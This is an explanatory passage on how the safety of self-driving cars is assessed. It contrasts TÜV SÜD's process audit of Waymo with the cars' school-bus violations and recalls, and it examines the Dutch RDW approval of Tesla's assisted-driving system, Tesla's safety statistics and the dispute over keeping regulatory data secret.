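Both were process audits. Waymo does not claim that TÜV SÜD drove the cars, reran the simulations or agreed that the cars are safe enough. Meeting ISO 15026-2 would not show that the cars are safe enough, because the standard covers the structure and contents of a safety case and sets no requirements for how a car behaves.

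Suppose a safety case claims that the cars stop for school buses and cites 500 simulated encounters. A process auditor can confirm that somebody wrote the claim in the right form, attached the results and had a colleague review them. The safety case could pass all these checks even if every simulated bus was on the car's own side of the road, which would leave the claim unsupported for buses coming the other way.

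Waymo's chief safety officer accurately described the audit as a check on "our methods and processes". But the announcement ends with the claim that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is more than document reviews, interviews and a site visit can establish. The announcement lists no exceptions or weaknesses, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditors found any. It also doesn't mention school buses, although a federal inquiry involving them had begun the month before.

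### The school-bus incidents

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, typically flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | The road-safety regulator NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a software fix, by its own account |
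| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles for the same fault |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin stops for a school bus, then drives past it |
| 3 March 2026 | The accident investigator NTSB publishes a preliminary account |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

The inquiry followed video from Atlanta of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

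NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the fullest description of a single incident. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car stopped and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

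This happened about two months after Waymo announced that its remote assistance had passed an audit. One wrong answer does not prove the audit wrong, since well-trained people make mistakes and TÜV SÜD had checked policies and practices, not the accuracy of every answer. But the incident shows a design weakness that an assessor could have looked for by asking what the car does when the agent is wrong. Waymo's announcement had stressed that the car does not rely solely on the agent and always chooses the safest course. Yet the car was already doing the safe thing, and after an agent more than 1,000 miles away gave it a wrong answer, it made an illegal pass.

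Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers break this law too, so Waymo's violations should be compared with theirs. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. He also reports that Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers from the start. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed.

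### Whether the fix worked

In a recall query, NHTSA asks whether a maker's remedy was adequate. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. In the November query, NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential in the filing.

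Without the total number of incidents, knowing that most happened after the fix does little to show whether it helped. Waymo finished the update about three months into the school year, and the period afterwards covered about nine months of school. If the cars had passed 10 buses in the first three months and 15 in the next nine, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. The fleet may also have grown, and publicity may have led more people to report incidents.

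The recall was meant to make the cars stay stopped, so even halving the rate would be a poor result. The January incident also shows that the problem could recur after the fix, at least when a remote agent gave the wrong answer.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly because Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. Bot Mutiny could not check Waymo's statement independently.

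Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company can know the next one works. He also reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars at those hours, or steered the cars away from buses the district was tracking online. These measures would have protected children whether or not engineers had found the fault.

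Most of the evidence comes from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta's reports depended on somebody seeing the car and recording it. The public therefore learned of the fault largely through schools and bystanders. Waymo may have known earlier from its own data. An assessor should ask why the cars kept running if it knew, or why its monitoring missed the violations if it did not.

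The NTSB is still investigating, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency can only make recommendations, but these could help other companies avoid the same mistake.

In late November 2026, Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Like stopped school buses, these are uncommon situations with their own rules. Koopman suggested that a system trained end to end, from sensor data straight to driving decisions, might have difficulty with such situations. He did not claim that this caused the school-bus incidents, and investigators have not yet said what did.

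### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the published comparisons. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published one of the main studies in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. Staff of Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re wrote an earlier study, from December 2024, using insurance claims.

| | Crash study | Insurance study |
|---|---|---|
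| Distance without a driver | 56.7 million miles | 25.3 million miles |
| Outcome | Crashes in which somebody was hurt | Liability claims for injury or damage |
| Benchmark | Crash records of human drivers in the same cities | Insurance claims against human drivers in the same areas |
| Main result | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer damage claims |
| Authors | Waymo | Waymo and Swiss Re |

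The crash study also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

Outsiders can check part of this. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes much of the data, so it would be hard for Waymo to leave out many serious crashes without anyone noticing. The journal's reviewers examined the crash study's method. Swiss Re had its own claims data and a commercial reason to estimate risk accurately. But the mileage comes from Waymo, and its researchers chose many details of the comparison, such as how to allow for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. A study by people with no tie to Waymo, using independently checked mileage records, would be stronger evidence.

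Modest errors in the benchmark could not explain differences this large. If the true human rate of serious-injury crashes were 30% lower than Kusano and colleagues assumed, Waymo's rate would still be about 79% lower than the human rate. The result for deaths is much less certain, because human drivers at the 2013 American average would have had only about 0.6 fatal outcomes in 56.7 million miles.

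The crash study covers driving up to January 2025, before the school year in which Austin reported the violations. The study counted crashes, not illegal passes, so it could not have detected the fault even if the software already had it. If a later update introduced the fault, the study describes different software and, as Koopman argues, the earlier miles did not predict how safely the cars would behave around school buses.

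### How both records can be true

An overall injury rate can hide a dangerous fault in a rare situation. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 50 million miles and has 30 injury crashes, 80% fewer than the 150 that human drivers would have had. The fleet also meets 5,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 50 of them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child, the expected number of injured children is 0.05, which is far too small to show up in the total.

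If the cars passed all 5,000 school buses, the expected number of injured children would rise to five, and the fleet would have 35 injury crashes instead of 30, still 77% fewer than the human drivers. These figures are invented, but they show that a fleet could completely fail to obey one important rule and still have an excellent average. The pedestrian detector that scored 97% overall while missing 40% of pedestrians at night had the same problem.

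One of Koopman's readers replied that people break traffic rules every day, and that cars that are safer overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare cases. That is a good argument against banning a fleet that prevents many injuries, but a weak one for doing nothing about the fault. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day and still prevented most of the injuries it prevents now. The cars' overall safety should inform whether they may operate at all, but decisions about where and when they operate should take the specific fault into account.

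### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over, so the car is not self-driving despite the system's name. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, so the RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle law, which requires an equivalent level of safety. The approval is provisional until the other member states vote on it.

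The RDW assessed the car's behaviour, which TÜV SÜD did not do at Waymo. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment of more than 18 months, with over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. The conditions included busy city traffic and extreme weather. The RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, which compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not.

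The assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Covering that distance in the RDW's own 3,000 hours or so would have required an average speed of 600 kilometres an hour, so most of the data must have come from elsewhere, presumably mainly from Tesla's test cars. The RDW says it validated Tesla's process for collecting data, which is useful, but the sample could still be unrepresentative if skilled test drivers were at the wheel.

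In April, the RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it described the system as "at least as safe". It gave no figures for either claim. Both claims compare the system with other assistance systems, whereas the test in Regulation 171 is whether a system is riskier than a manually driven vehicle. A system could be safer than the others and still fail that test if all such systems led drivers to pay less attention.

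The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that no public evidence supports the RDW's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety. ETSC says independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also cites US federal investigations into the American version, including one into cars running red lights. The RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, problems in America do not prove that the European version is dangerous, nor do American safety statistics show that it is safe.

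### Tesla's figures and the Dutch record

Tesla has made much bolder claims than the RDW. According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), its leaders have cited figures that rate the system as up to ten times safer than human drivers. Tesla gave these figures to the Dutch and Swedish authorities. Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the figures amounted to misleading marketing. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* puts the exaggeration at about a factor of three.

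The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had not relied on those statistics (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

A later Reuters investigation examined the research Tesla had done in Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that Tesla compared cars driven by its own professional drivers using the system with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the work and found two main problems:

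- The cars with the system had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted behaviours such as honking, infrequent use of indicators and hard braking instead. Hard braking may say something about crash risk, but the researchers considered honking and use of indicators poor measures.
- Professional drivers know the system better than ordinary owners do. A difference between the two groups could come from the drivers and not the software.

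All seven said the study provided no evidence for Tesla's central claim that the system prevents fatal crashes. Tesla did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

Tesla has since published collision counts from customers' cars in five European countries. According to Reuters, the counts cover more than 100 million kilometres of driving between April and August. Cars using the system had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, compared with 137 and 490 for manually driven cars.

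These counts mean little without the distance each group drove. The manually driven cars had about 52 times as many collisions, so the two rates would be equal if those cars had also driven about 52 times as far. Even with distances, the comparison would need to allow for drivers who use the system mainly on easy roads. It should also count crashes in which the driver took over just before impact, as Regulation 171 does when the takeover came within the last five seconds.

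In June, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's figures for 10 April to 5 June, as reported in Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, included three collisions on smaller roads over 23.6 million kilometres. Both statements could be true if nobody in the collisions needed medical help and no airbag went off, or if the system played no part in them, but the RDW did not define "relevant".

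Even a record without deaths would not show much over this distance. By the earlier formula, 24 million kilometres without a death supports 95% confidence only that the system's death rate is below one per eight million kilometres. Human drivers in the US had about one death per 148 million kilometres in 2013. The RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so it should at least learn about ordinary collisions sooner.

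### The secrecy dispute

The RDW has not published the evidence behind its decision. It says that releasing details of how it evaluated the system would violate Tesla's commercial secrets, according to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026). Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that the RDW was withholding far too much.

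Some secrecy is reasonable. A hazard analysis can show competitors how a system works, and a maker might stop sharing candid documents if it expected newspapers to publish them.

But the RDW could publish much of this without revealing the design. It could list the types of situation it tested, the number of runs in each, and how often the driver had to intervene. It could also define a "relevant incident" and name the assistance systems it used for comparison. Outsiders could then judge, which they cannot do now, whether 1,000 test runs included enough cyclists at junctions, for example.

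The emails also show that Tesla repeatedly sought a less intensive examination and had some success in shaping the terms and methods of the tests. RDW staff often answered in conciliatory language about "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on the regulation of automated vehicles reviewed the emails and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality.

The RDW replied that it assesses all makers objectively and independently, and that contact with them is a routine part of the process. Assessors need to discuss tests with the people who built the system, and friendly emails do not prove that anyone lowered a pass mark. A maker's influence on the choice of tests is more worrying, because the maker is likely to know which situations its car handles badly. The RDW could answer this criticism better by publishing test results than by giving general assurances.

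### Recognition in the rest of the EU

Other EU countries can accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. Slovenia did so, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. By early December, twelve countries, including Italy but not Germany, had recognised the approval, though they had not necessarily each assessed the system themselves.

France objected to the car's speed and its monitoring of drivers, and said in September that it would run its own tests. Drivers could originally set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the maximum to 10%, or 55 in the same zone. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the RDW approved the change in early November. Jakobi adds that the setting now returns to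 zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, and that attention warnings come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

These changes are good evidence that further reviewers can alter a system that one competent authority has already approved, but they do not show how many crashes will be prevented. Technical judgement is also hard to separate from politics here, since governments were responding to both public criticism and Tesla's lobbying.

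EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The member states did not vote at two earlier meetings, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next meeting had moved to 15 December. On 4 December, the French transport minister said that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. If the member states reject the system, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months, Jakobi reports.

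### Judging an audit by a service record

Waymo's low injury rate is evidence of how safe its cars are, but it does not show how much the audit improved their safety. Most of the published miles were driven before TÜV SÜD finished the audit, so the audit cannot account for the low rate over those miles.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate before and after the audit would not isolate the audit's effect. The company has changed its software and enlarged its fleet since November 2025, and any of these changes could affect the rate. Another robotaxi company without an audit would also make a poor comparison, because its cars, streets and engineers would differ.

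TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's procedures met certain standards. A company can follow those procedures while its cars pass stopped school buses, so the incidents do not prove that the audit was wrong. But the finding would be equally true of a fleet with or without this fault, so it gives parents little information about the fault. The audit would have been more useful to them if the published results had included how Waymo detects traffic violations, who can order the cars off the road, and how much evidence staff need before they call a fix complete. Parents could then have checked those answers against the events of the following year.

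The RDW's conclusion is easier to test because it concerns the system itself. Suppose the authority published the number of collisions and kilometres driven for Tesla's system and for comparable systems from other makers. If Tesla's collision rate were clearly higher on similar roads, the claim that its system is at least as safe would look wrong. The monthly reports may already contain half of the necessary data.

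Because countries recognised the approval in different months, researchers could also follow the same Tesla models across those countries and see whether crashes rose or fell when each one allowed the system. Counting every crash, whether or not the system was on, would avoid disputes about who was in control just before impact. This would test the system, and therefore the RDW's judgement of it, but it would not show whether the assessment had made the system safer.

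The November changes come closer to testing that, because outside reviewers brought them about. Researchers could compare speeds and collisions in the same cars before and after Tesla cut the speed margin. They would have to allow for winter weather, and could measure only the combined effect of any changes that arrived in the same update. The comparison would still measure how much a reviewer's objection changed what happened on the road, which neither fleet's overall crash rate can show.
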